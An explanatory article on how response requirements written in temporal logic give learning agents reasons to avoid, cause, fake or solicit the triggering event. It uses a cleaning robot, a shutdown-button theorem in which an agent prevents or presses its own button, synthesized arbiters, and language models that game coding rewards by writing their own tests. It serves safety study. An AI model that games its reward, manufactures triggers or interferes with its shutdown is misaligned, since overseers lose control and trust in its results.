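# Requiring a Triggering Event to Occur, and the Incentive to Cause It

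## How a requirement to respond can be met without ever responding

Many rules for machines, firms and people have the form "if this happens, do that". An engineer must attend to an alarm, a shop must answer a complaint, and a cleaner must mop up a spill. Such a rule is a response requirement, and the event that calls for the response is its trigger. A well-known weakness of response requirements is that an agent can meet one by making sure the trigger never occurs. The obvious repair is to give credit only when the trigger did occur, but an agent that earns credit for responding may then have a reason to cause the trigger.

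A cleaning robot shows both problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of accident in machine learning. Suppose that its designers tell it to clean every mess. It can wait for messes and clean them, as the designers intend. It can also lock the office door so that nobody comes in to make a mess, or tip over a bucket and mop up the water. In all three cases, the robot has cleaned every mess there was. Which of the three it learns to do depends on how the designers turn their instruction into a reward, and to describe that we need a few terms from reinforcement learning and logic.

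### Agents, runs and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring it reward. Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of actions and a set of states, which might describe where a robot stands, whether the door is locked, and whether there is water on the floor. For each state and action, it gives a numerical reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the reward and probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

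A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. An episode, or run, is the sequence of states and actions that results when the agent follows a policy from a starting state to the last step. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), every run has a fixed number of steps, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

The chance of a mess at the next step is one of the MDP's probabilities, so it depends partly on what the robot does now. Locking the door lowers that chance, and tipping the bucket makes a mess certain. The designers' instruction isn't part of the definition of an MDP, and it affects what the robot learns only as far as the reward reflects it.

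To connect the instruction to the MDP, designers attach labels to states. A label is a yes-or-no fact, such as "a mess appears" or "the robot cleans up". Designers write formal requirements entirely in terms of these labels.

### Always and eventually

Such requirements are usually written in temporal logic. Linear temporal logic, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Pnueli, adds operators about time to the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). The operator G, for "globally", means "always", so G p is true if p is true now and at every later step. F, for "finally", means "eventually", so F p is true if p is true now or at some later step. The two can be nested. In an example from the same survey, an office robot must visit a certain room again and again. This is written G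 F room, which means that at every step, the robot is visiting the room or will visit it later.

The response requirement for the cleaning robot is

G(mess → F clean).

This reads "always, if there is a mess, then eventually there is a clean-up". It means that at every step of the run where a mess appears, the robot cleans up at that step or a later one. The arrow is the "if ... then" of elementary logic, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so when there is no mess, the conditional is true whatever the robot does.

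Take three runs of five steps each.

- In the first, no mess appears at any step. The conditional is true at all five steps because its "if" part is false at all five, so the formula holds.
- In the second, a mess appears at step 2 and the robot cleans up at step 4. At step 2 the "if" part is true and so is the "then" part, because a clean-up is still to come. At the other steps there is no mess. The formula holds.
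- In the third, a mess appears at step 2 and the robot never cleans up. The conditional is false at step 2, so the formula fails.

The first and second runs both satisfy the requirement, but for different reasons. Suppose that the robot had been unable to clean. The second run would then have violated the formula, while the first would have satisfied it exactly as before. The clean-up clause did no work in the first run, which is what logicians mean when they say that the run satisfies the formula vacuously. (Verification researchers have built a formal test on this idea of removing the response, and they use the word "witness" for a run like the second, on which the requirement is exercised.)

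Two more details of the formula matter once an agent looks for the easiest way to satisfy it. One clean-up counts as the response to every mess before it, so a robot that lets three messes pile up and mops once satisfies G(mess → F clean) as fully as a robot that mops three times. And on a run of fixed length, "eventually" means by the last step, so if a mess appears at step 5 of 5, the robot has to clean it up within that step or fail.

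Engineers encountered vacuous satisfaction long before anyone trained agents on formulas. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives the example of a requirement that a system must eventually acknowledge every request. If an error in the engineers' model of the system prevents any request from happening, the model passes the check, but the check shows nothing about how the system answers requests. The traditional name is antecedent failure, the antecedent being the "if" part of the requirement.

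The mistake can also be in the formula itself. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to translate English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that a vehicle's speed should, at some time in the first 30 seconds, go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote a conditional where an "and" belonged. The resulting formula requires that at some time in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays over 100 for the next 20 seconds. Every car satisfies this, even one that never reaches 100, so no test against the formula can fail. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the conditional is true at that moment. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the conditional is true at the start, because the speed stays above 100 for the first 20.

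In these cases the trigger is missing by accident. With a learning agent, whether the trigger occurs can also depend on the agent's policy. Bacchiani illustrates this with FrozenLake, a small grid world used as a standard test problem, in which the agent must reach a goal square without entering a hole. One square is labeled "act", and any agent that steps on it must later visit a square labeled "reset". Bacchiani marks two routes to the goal, each eight moves long. One crosses "act" and later passes through "reset", and the other never touches "act". Both satisfy the full specification, so an ordinary evaluation gives them the same score. The map does not force the agent to avoid "act", since the route through it is just as short. An agent that settles on the other route has selected a policy under which the duty to reset never arises.

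### From a formula to a reward

In an ordinary MDP, reward depends only on the present state and action. Whether the robot has answered a mess depends on the history of the run, so a reward for answering messes must too. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) handles this by assigning values to temporal logic formulas that describe patterns of behaviour over time.

A common way to use such a formula is to build a monitor, a small machine that reads the run's labels step by step and stores just enough information to decide whether the formula holds. For G(mess → F clean) it needs two memory states, "nothing owed" and "clean-up owed". It starts in "nothing owed". A mess without a clean-up at the same step moves it to "clean-up owed", and a clean-up moves it back. If the run ends in "nothing owed", the formula held. When the learning agent has access to both the monitor's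 state and the office's state, the problem is an ordinary MDP again and standard learning methods apply.

The designer must also choose a credit rule, which sets how much reward a run earns given whether the trigger and the response occurred. The simplest rule gives a single reward at the end of the run if the formula held. Bacchiani notes that an agent that maximises this reward maximises only the probability that the formula holds. The run without a mess therefore earns as much as the run in which the robot cleaned one up.

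Other monitors give rewards during the run, which can be worse for a response requirement. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the standard construction, in which the monitor gives a reward of 1 in its accepting states (those that count as success) and 0 in the rest. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) also gives a reward at each visit to an accepting state. In the cleaning robot's monitor, the accepting state is "nothing owed", and the robot starts there. A run of five steps without a mess therefore gets a total reward of 5, while a run with a mess at step 2 and a clean-up at step 4 gets only 3, because the monitor is outside the accepting state for two steps.

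Adalat and Belardinelli's own proposal is to grade satisfaction from 0 to 1 instead of as true or false, which gives the agent more to learn from. It does not help with vacuity, because under their definitions a conditional whose "if" part has the value 0 gets the full value 1.

Other credit rules reward each response. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, mention both kinds of reward, one based on whether the run satisfied the formula and the other on how many times it did so. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, discuss rewards for a goal that a command triggers. A designer can reward every step at which the goal holds after the first command, so that one command is enough for the rest of the run. A designer can also reward only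 the first time the goal holds after each command, so that every further reward needs a new command. Under the second rule, a robot that lets three messes pile up and mops once gets one reward, while a robot that mops up the same three messes one at a time gets three.

The table gives what each of the three example runs earns, with one unit for each payment.

| Run (five steps) | Does the formula hold? | Paid once, at the end | Paid at each step with nothing owed | Paid per mess answered |
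|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mess | Yes, vacuously | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Mess at step 2, clean-up at step 4 | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mess at step 2, no clean-up | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only a rule that rewards each response gives the robot a higher score for cleaning up a mess than for having no mess to clean up. It also gives a higher score for two messes and two clean-ups than for one of each, no matter where the messes came from.

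### Avoiding, causing, faking and soliciting a trigger

Amodei and colleagues describe both failures. A robot rewarded for not seeing messes might close its eyes, and a robot rewarded for cleaning messes might make messes to clean. They class both as reward hacking, behaviour that earns the reward as literally specified but defeats the designer's intent. For response requirements, the possibilities fall into four kinds, according to what the agent does to the trigger.

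Trigger avoidance is acting to stop the trigger from occurring, so as not to have to respond. For example, the robot might lock the office door or, in a case from Amodei and colleagues, hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new types of mess. Closing its eyes is slightly different, because the mess is still on the floor and the robot has only kept it from being labelled. If the monitor takes its labels from the robot's own camera, closing its eyes has the same effect on the reward as avoiding the trigger, but the people who work in the office still have the mess.

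Trigger manufacture is causing the trigger in order to earn credit for the response. For example, a robot might tip over a bucket so that it can mop up the water. An inspector who checked only that there was a mess and that the robot cleaned it up would find nothing wrong.

An agent can fake a trigger by reporting or acting as if the event had happened when it hadn't. The robot might log a spill that never occurred and then mop a dry floor. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses pours bleach down the drain to appear successful. That robot fakes the work more than the mess, but both robots create a record of cleaning that no mess required.

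The fourth possibility is a solicited trigger, which needs a person to make the request. Thiébaux and colleagues imagine a health care robot that helps elderly or disabled people, bringing them coffee or looking for their glasses, and they suggest a reward for each patient's request that it answers in time. Such a robot could earn more reward by asking a patient every few minutes whether she would like something. When she says yes, her request is real and the robot answers it promptly, but she might not have asked for anything that afternoon if the robot had left her alone. Solicitation is also the hardest of the four to condemn, because good carers also ask patients whether they would like something.

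The distinctions matter because a check that catches one kind of conduct can miss another. Inspecting the floor exposes a faked spill but not a real one that the robot caused on purpose. A record of who knocked over the bucket would expose that, but a similar record of who made each request would list only the patient, and the robot would appear blameless.

If the robot gets a single reward at the end, it gains nothing from extra messes, real or invented, and has an incentive to avoid them. Rewarding each response instead removes the reward for a run with no messes, but it also lets the robot gain from every mess. When does a fix for trigger avoidance lead an agent to cause, fake or solicit triggers, and how can a designer write the requirement to prevent this?

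## When an agent gains by avoiding a trigger and when it gains by causing one

An agent has a reason to cause a trigger if it expects to earn more when the trigger occurs than when it doesn't, and a reason to prevent the trigger if it expects to earn less. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the trigger already was and on how much the agent must give up to interfere. The formulas and examples below are illustrations that do not come from the literature, and their numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

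### One trigger

Suppose the trigger can occur at most once in a run, and the agent decides at the start whether to interfere. Its choice then depends on five quantities.

- p is the probability that the trigger occurs if the agent leaves things alone.
- w1 is the value the agent expects if the trigger occurs and it then acts as well as it can.
- w0 is the value it expects if the trigger does not occur.
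- k is the cost to the agent of causing the trigger.
- b is the cost to the agent of preventing it.

An agent that leaves things alone expects p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0. An agent that causes the trigger expects w1 − k. The difference is

gain from causing = (1 − p)(w1 − w0) − k.

An agent that prevents the trigger expects w0 − b, so

gain from preventing = p(w0 − w1) − b.

The first formula contains 1 − p because causing a trigger changes nothing in the runs where it would have occurred anyway. The second contains p because an agent can prevent a trigger only in runs where it would otherwise have occurred. As long as the agent does not enjoy interfering for its own sake, so that k and b are zero or more, at most one of the two gains can be positive.

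Suppose that a mess appears in the cleaning robot's office in one shift out of five, so p = 0.2. Cleaning succeeds 90% of the time. A full reward is 1, and each attempt subtracts 0.1. The robot's best choice after a mess is to clean, so w1 = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Under the plain requirement G(mess → F clean), with a single reward at the end of the shift, a shift without a mess earns the full reward, so w0 = 1. If the robot loses b by locking the door, preventing the mess this way gains it 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) − b = 0.04 − b. The robot therefore benefits from locking the door if b is less than 0.04.

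Suppose the designer tries to fix the requirement by demanding that a mess occurs *and* that the robot cleans every mess. A shift without a mess now earns nothing, so w0 = 0, and causing a mess gains 0.8 × (0.8 − 0) − k, which is 0.64 − k. The change removes an incentive to prevent messes worth at most 0.04 and creates an incentive to cause them worth up to 0.64. If k is 0.05 for locking the door and 0.1 for tipping over a bucket, the robot had no reason to interfere under the original requirement, but under the new one it gains 0.54 by tipping the bucket.

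The repair doesn't always make things worse. For different offices and robots, the table shows the most the robot can gain from each kind of interference, before subtracting what it loses by interfering.

| Chance of a mess if the robot does nothing | Chance that cleaning succeeds | Preventing a mess, original requirement | Causing a mess, repaired requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
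| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

An agent has the most to gain from causing a trigger when the trigger is rare and the agent responds well, and from avoiding it when the trigger is common and the agent responds badly. Let p be the chance of a mess and w1 the robot's expected value from one. With these two credit rules, preventing a mess is worth at most p(1 − w1) and causing one is worth at most (1 − p)w1. Requiring a mess therefore strengthens the robot's incentive to interfere whenever w1 is greater than p. This is usually true when a competent agent responds to a rare event, such as a fire crew responding to a fire.

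A robot that never failed and lost no reward by cleaning would have a w1 of 1, the same as w0 under the original requirement. If interfering also lost it no reward, tipping the bucket, locking the door and waiting would be equally good. Bacchiani proves a more general result for agents that earn a single reward when a specification holds. If a policy is certain to satisfy a demanding specification, it is also optimal for any weaker specification that the demanding one implies. Always making a mess and cleaning it up is therefore optimal for this robot even under the original requirement, and which optimal policy it learns may depend only on how its learning method breaks ties. A small chance of failure or a small loss of reward from cleaning makes the shift without a mess strictly better.

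The robot can also do better than the first formula by waiting until near the end of the shift and tipping the bucket only if no mess has appeared. It then incurs k only when it needs to, so its gain is (1 − p)(w1 − w0 − k), or 0.56 with the numbers above. This is positive whenever w1 − w0 is greater than k, however common messes are. The robot can't wait in the same way to prevent a mess, because it has to lock the door before it knows whether one was coming.

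### The same choice with a shutdown button

A theorem by Elliott Thornley about shutdown buttons has almost the same structure. The trigger is the button being pressed, and the response is the agent shutting down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a version in which the agent can leave the button alone, in which case it will be pressed with probability g, or can lower that probability to f or raise it to h. The formulas above cover this case if h − g replaces 1 − p and g − f replaces p. The same substitution is useful for the robot, which may be able to make a mess more likely without making it certain. If leaving full cups near the edges of desks raised the chance of a mess from 0.2 to 0.6, it would be worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 under the repaired requirement, and it would be much harder to spot than a tipped bucket.

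Thornley's theorem is that an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what follows when nobody presses it, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what follows when it is pressed. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what results, not about what it did to the button. The costs k and b are therefore both zero, and any difference between w1 and w0, however small, is enough to make the agent interfere.

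Thorstad's objections mostly concern that assumption and the size of the values. He argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would not be indifferent between obeying a request to shut down and thwarting it, which here means that b could be large. He also points out that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, which should lower the value the agent places on not shutting down. Neither point applies to the cleaning robot as described, because a spill is not evidence about whether its job is worth doing, though a complaint or a request for help might be.

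Lost production can discourage an agent from causing or preventing a trigger, as fines or effort can. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) examines a car-making agent with a stop button. The agent is discouraged from pressing or disabling the button when doing so means it makes fewer cars.

The point in the run at which w0 and w1 are compared also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a machine that, when it shuts down, receives whatever it would have expected to earn once it had reached the button. Such a machine can still have an incentive to take a route that never passes the button. The right comparison for w1 is therefore the value the agent expects on the route where the trigger never occurs.

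The formulas assume that the agent knows the probabilities and costs, or at least acts as if it did. They also assume that it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its expected reward. A risk-averse robot would give up more than 0.04 in reward to lock the door, because locking it replaces a small chance of failure with a certain reward. Finally, they assume that the agent can affect the trigger. If nothing the robot does changes whether a mess appears, it gains nothing by trying, whatever w0 and w1 are.

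### Credit for every response

So far the robot has earned at most one reward per shift. Suppose instead that it earns 1 for each mess it cleans up, over a shift of 100 steps. Tipping the bucket and cleaning up a mess each take one step and subtract 0.1 from its reward. To keep the example simple, cleaning always succeeds.

If four messes appear that the robot didn't cause and it cleans them all, it earns 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If it spends the whole shift tipping the bucket and mopping up, it completes 50 loops and earns 50 × 0.8 = 40. If it cleans the four messes and spends the rest of the shift on loops, it completes 48 loops and earns 3.6 + 48 × 0.8 = 42.

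When the robot is rewarded for each response, the chance of an unaided mess hardly matters. In the one-mess example, a common trigger left the robot little to gain by causing one, because a mess would probably have come anyway. Here, the robot can always add another mess to the ones that come by themselves, as long as it has time. A loop takes two steps and earns 0.8, or 0.4 per step, so a robot with other work that earned more than 0.4 per step would leave the bucket alone. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* suggests that its car-making agent prefers to put its resources where they produce value. The same preference leads the robot to make messes when it is otherwise idle.

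By contrast, the repaired requirement in the one-mess example gave the robot a single reward at the end if a mess had occurred and it had cleaned every mess. Tipping the bucket a second time and cleaning up would each lower its return by another 0.1 and bring no further reward. If cleaning succeeds 90% of the time, a second mess also lowers the chance that the robot has cleaned everything from 0.9 to 0.81. The robot therefore causes at most one mess, and none if a mess has already appeared. Scoring the share of messes that the robot cleans would also remove the reward for cleaning a larger number of them. A single reward doesn't weaken the incentive to cause the first mess, though, and causing the trigger even once may do serious harm if the trigger is a fire.

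Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 on an agent that learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it lost no reward by undoing its progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

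Klassen's slides contain a smaller version of the problem. Each step gives the rider a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a reward of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward followed by a step back now earns 3 − 2 = 1. If there is no time limit and no discount on later rewards, the rider can earn more than 100 by repeating this, without ever reaching the goal. Like tipping the bucket, stepping back loses little reward and puts the agent where it can earn the added reward again.

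Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the extra reward, and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount rate, which is 1 when later rewards count in full. Under this scheme, as Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, puts it, no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the extra reward. In Klassen's example, a step back now loses the 3 that the step forward earned, and going to and fro only costs the rider its 2 steps.

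The designer of the cleaning robot could give a clean floor a potential of 0 and a floor with a mess on it a potential of −1. The robot then loses 1 when a mess appears and gains 1 when it cleans the mess up. In a tip-and-clean loop, these two amounts cancel and the robot loses 0.2 overall. Over a shift that starts with a clean floor, the gains and losses from changes in potential add up to 0 if the floor is clean at the end and −1 if it isn't, however many messes came and went.

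Rewards of this form can stop loops, but they don't remove the incentive to avoid the trigger. They are meant to help an agent learn faster without changing which policies are best, so if the best policy under the original rule is to lock the door, it stays the best policy after the designer adds them. Bacchiani proves that one such reward, which grows as the run gets closer to satisfying the formula, has the same optimal policies as the single reward at the end, including the vacuous ones.

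### A penalty for each mess

The scheme with potentials deducts 1 from the robot's reward for every mess, whoever made it, and adds the 1 back when the robot cleans it up. The designer could also deduct a different amount. Suppose that the robot earns 1 for each mess it cleans, that cleaning always succeeds and lowers its total reward by 0.1, and that the designer deducts a penalty d whenever a mess appears.

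The robot nets 1 − 0.1 − k − d by causing a mess, so it gains by causing messes if d is below 0.9 − k. If it prevents a mess, it avoids d and the effort of cleaning but loses the reward, so it gains by preventing messes if d is above 0.9 + b. When d is between these values, the robot has no reason to do either. This safe range has width k + b.

With k = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the designer has to choose a penalty d between 0.8 and 0.95 so that the robot gains neither by causing a mess nor by preventing one. The penalty does not weaken the robot's reason to clean, because once a mess is on the floor the robot has already lost d and can still gain 0.9 by mopping. The difficulty is choosing a penalty within this range, which narrows as k and b shrink. If both are zero, only a penalty of exactly 0.9 works, which makes w0 equal to w1.

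The window is often narrower than this, because one act can prevent several messes. If locking the door costs 0.05 and prevents all four messes that would have appeared that day, the cost per mess is 0.0125, and the top of the window falls from 0.95 to 0.9125.

Different messes also need different penalties. Suppose cleaning a coffee spill lowers the robot's utility by 0.1 and cleaning a paint spill lowers it by 0.4. With the same k and b as before, the safe window is 0.8 to 0.95 for coffee and 0.5 to 0.65 for paint, so no single penalty is in both. If the designer compromises on 0.7, the robot gains 0.1 by spilling coffee and 0.05 by keeping out a painter who was about to spill paint.

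The window moves as the robot improves, too. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 0.85 for coffee, which is inside the window, and the robot's loss from cleaning then falls with practice from 0.1 to 0.02. The window for coffee is now 0.88 to 1.03, so the robot gains 0.03 from each cup it knocks over, even though the requirement and the penalty haven't changed.

### What a learning agent has to find first

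These sums describe what the best policy would earn, but an agent that learns by trial and error also has to find that policy. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal, the agent must reach the goal at least once before it can learn the best way there. The time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its initial estimates of its actions' values are too low, but grows much more slowly if those estimates are optimistic and the environment has no randomness.

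An agent can easily discover some kinds of manufacture by chance. A robot that picks at random among five actions, including tipping the bucket and mopping, has a 1 in 25 chance of tipping and then mopping in any two successive steps, so it will probably do so several times in its first shift. A method that required a particular sequence of ten actions would come up about once in ten million attempts. If a designer sees no manufacture early in training, the agent may not have found it yet.

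The size of the gain also matters, because the agent has to notice it. Suppose the first robot has p = 0.2 and loses no reward by interfering. Under the original requirement, locking the door earns 1 every shift and leaving things alone earns 0.96 on average. Because results without the lock vary, a learner would need about 60 shifts before the difference reached two standard errors, a common rule of thumb. Under the repaired requirement, tipping the bucket earns 0.8 on average and leaving things alone earns 0.16, so two or three shifts of each are enough. The repair therefore gives the robot a stronger incentive to interfere and lets it learn that incentive much more quickly.

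Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how such discoveries spread in a different setting. They trained language models to solve programming problems in 325 runs, using environments with known loopholes. In one environment, a model could write its own test function and earn full reward when its code passed that test, whether or not the code worked. They recorded the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited the loophole.

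How often a model used the loophole before training did not determine how soon it came to rely on it. Some models that rarely used it at the start came to rely on it quickly, and repeated runs with the same settings reached the halfway mark at different times. More attempts at each problem could speed up the shift, which the paper attributes to a higher chance that a rare exploit turns up and gets reinforced. Putting easy problems first also tended to speed it up. The paper suggests this may be because correct solutions are rare when only hard problems remain, so they compete less with the exploit.

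None of these models had a trigger it could bring about, so the results apply to causing triggers only by analogy. If the analogy holds, the rarer a trigger is, the more the agent gains by causing it and the less often it earns anything by responding to a real one.

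## The case for requiring that the trigger occurs

Engineers have good reasons to require that the trigger occurs, even though requiring a mess gave the cleaning robot a reason to tip over its bucket. In model checking, a program examines every possible run of a system, or of a model of the system, and reports whether a formula holds on all of them. If the formula fails, the program usually supplies a run that violates it, which the engineer can study to find the error. If the formula holds, there is no such run to study, so a mistake that makes a formula hold can go unnoticed for much longer than one that makes it fail.

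Vacuity detection is a further check, which Purandare and Somenzi describe in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* as a search for properties that hold in a model and would still hold if strengthened. Such properties often signal a problem in the model, in its environment or in the property itself. Purandare and Somenzi credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi then extended the method to more expressive languages and examined each formula in finer detail.

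### Testing whether every part of a formula matters

Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in synthesis*, report that most commercial tools use Kupferman and Vardi's version of the test. It replaces one part of a formula at a time with the constant true or false, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. The constant is false for a part under an even number of negations and true for a part under an odd number. (The "if" part of a conditional counts as negated, because "if p then q" means "not p, or q".) For G(mess → F clean) on infinite runs, the test has three steps.

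1. Check that the formula holds on every run of the system.
2. Replace "clean" with false. The result is G(mess → false), which means that no mess ever appears. If the system passes this check too, the robot's cleaning played no part in the original result.
3. Replace "mess" with true. The result is G F clean, which means that the robot cleans again and again forever. If the system passes this check, the messes played no part, because the robot would have cleaned anyway.

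A system satisfies the requirement non-vacuously if it passes the original check and fails both of the stronger ones. To fail both, it needs only one run that contains a mess and one run on which the robot eventually stops cleaning for good. These runs are the witnesses.

A vacuous pass is a warning, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. For example, a rule about what to do in a fire should hold vacuously in a building that never has one. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite reports that engineers do not regard every vacuity in real applications as a problem.

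Sometimes no system could supply a witness because the specification itself is at fault. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues give the example G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant). Since the system is always either busy or not busy, this is equivalent to G F grant, and "busy" makes no difference in any system that satisfies it. They prove that a formula holds vacuously in every system that satisfies it exactly when one of its parts can be strengthened without changing what the whole formula means, so an engineer can look for this fault before any system exists. They also conclude from experience with model checking that no single definition of vacuity is better than all the others.

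### An arbiter that ignores requests

Witnesses matter even more when nobody designs the system by hand. In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a specification and a tool constructs a system that satisfies it. Fisman and colleagues repeat a common criticism that synthesis only shifts the difficulty from building a correct system to writing a correct specification. The tool may return any system that meets the specification, including one the engineer would immediately reject. Reinforcement learning with a formula as the reward has the same weakness.

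The running example of Bloem and colleagues is an arbiter, a component that decides which of two clients may use a shared resource. Client 1 sends a request r1 and the arbiter answers with a grant g1. Client 2 and the arbiter use r2 and g2 in the same way. The specification has three parts:

G(r1 → F g1), G(r2 → F g2) and G ¬(g1 ∧ g2).

The arbiter must eventually grant every request and must never give both grants at once. The smallest system the tool produced alternates forever between two states, one that grants client 1 and one that grants client 2. Every request receives a grant, but the requests have no effect on what the arbiter does, so a client that never asks for the resource still has it half the time.

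*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) discusses the same arbiter and suggests making the arrow point both ways, as in G(r1 ↔ F g1). Taken literally, that formula is too strong. If client 1 stays silent for five steps and then sends a request, the arbiter has to grant it, but the formula then fails at the first step, where there is no request but a grant is still to come. An arbiter that could send requests itself could satisfy the formula by setting r1 at every step and granting forever.

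Bloem and colleagues ask for witnesses instead. Their tool looks for a system on which every run satisfies the specification and on which, for each part that the test replaces, some run is a witness. Linear temporal logic cannot express the second condition. A formula in that logic describes a single run, and a system satisfies it when all the system's runs do, so an engineer has no way to write that at least one run must have some feature. Bloem and colleagues therefore use a small part of a richer logic, CTL*, which adds the operators A, "on every run", and E, "on some run". In this notation the non-vacuous version of the cleaning requirement is

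A G(mess → F clean) ∧ E F mess ∧ E F G ¬clean.

With the extra conditions, the tool produced an arbiter that ends up granting only client 1 on some runs and only client 2 on others, so the requests now affect its behavior. It still grants client 2 repeatedly when there are no requests, because the definition requires only one witness for each part.

Bloem and colleagues call system A less vacuous than system B if every sequence of requests that leads to a witness in B also does so in A, and at least one other sequence does so only in A. The tool searched for less and less vacuous systems with at most four states and reached an arbiter that eventually stops granting the resource to a client that has stopped asking for it. Bloem and colleagues prove that no system that meets this specification is less vacuous.

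Bloem and colleagues also tested whether the method brings systems closer to what engineers intend. They took three published arbiter specifications, deleted clauses that ruled out grants no request called for, and ran the tool on the rest. Each time it produced a system that satisfied the full specification, after three, four and one rounds of improvement respectively. They stress that this is not guaranteed in general. Unnecessary grants are also the fault these witnesses are best at exposing. The extra conditions made little difference to what the tool could solve. With an hour for each of 164 benchmark specifications, ordinary synthesis found a system for 85, and the non-vacuous version ran out of time on 3 of those.

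For some specifications, there is always a less vacuous system. Take (G r) → (F g), which requires a grant only if the request stays on forever. The useful witness here is a run with no grant. A system that waits ten steps before granting has such a run whenever the request lapses sooner. A system that waits eleven steps has all the same witnesses and at least one more, and the same is true of each longer wait. Scoring systems by how non-vacuous they are would therefore reward longer and longer delays.

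### Why the arbiter has no reason to create requests

Synthesis divides the labels into inputs, such as requests, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. When the engineer replaces g1 with false, the witness formula becomes F r1, which a run satisfies if client 1 sends a request at some point. Bloem and colleagues observe that every system has such a run, because the environment can send requests at any time. The same is true of any witness formula that contains only inputs and does not contradict itself. The condition closest to "a mess must occur" therefore changes nothing in synthesis. The witnesses that do change the arbiter require runs on which it stops granting.

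A designer could apply that part of the test to the cleaning robot with little risk. Requiring at least one run in which the robot eventually stops cleaning rules out a robot that mops all day regardless of the state of the floor.

Requiring a mess is riskier because an MDP has no strict division between inputs and outputs. The environment sets the label "mess" when somebody drops a cup, but the robot can also set it by tipping over its bucket, and so satisfy F mess itself.

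When a model checker finds no witness, an engineer looks for the mistake. In training, if the designer makes a witness part of the reward, nobody investigates a missing witness, and the learning method searches for a policy that produces one.

### Three ways to require a mess

A designer can apply the requirement to a learning agent by demanding a mess on every run, on at least one run, or on at least a certain share of runs. We can compare the three versions using the robot and the invented numbers from the previous section. In the robot's office, a mess appears without the robot's help in one shift out of five.

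If every run must contain a mess, the repaired requirement from the previous section applies, under which making a mess was worth up to 0.64 per shift. A robot that leaves messes to chance fails on four shifts out of five, and only a policy that guarantees a mess can meet the requirement on every shift.

If the requirement is only that some run contains a mess, the robot's policy has to leave the chance of a mess above zero. People dropping cups is enough to satisfy this. Because the requirement applies to the policy as a whole, a shift doesn't earn more for containing a mess, so the robot gains nothing by tipping the bucket. The requirement is also very weak. A robot that locks the door on 999 of 1,000 shifts still meets it, and so would a FrozenLake agent that took the route through "act" once in a million runs. A designer also can't show from past shifts that a robot has violated it, since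 a mess may still happen later. The robot has to make a mess itself only where messes would never happen otherwise, and even there a very rare one is enough.

The remaining option is to require a mess with probability at least δ. Let p again be the probability of a mess if the robot does nothing. If δ is no greater than p, a robot that leaves things alone meets the demand. If δ is greater than p, the robot has to make up the difference. Suppose that it tips the bucket at the end of a share q of the shifts that have been quiet. Messes then occur on p + (1 − p)q of all shifts, so the robot needs

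q = (δ − p)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, q is 0.125, so the robot spills water on one quiet shift in eight. If δ is less than p, the robot can avoid some messes by locking the door on a share 1 − δ/p of its shifts and still meet the demand, assuming that a locked door keeps out every mess. Demanding a mess on every run is the same as setting δ to 1, and demanding one on some run is the same as allowing any δ above 0.

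The safest choice is δ = p, but p differs between offices. The table shows what happens if a designer sets δ to 0.2 for all of them.

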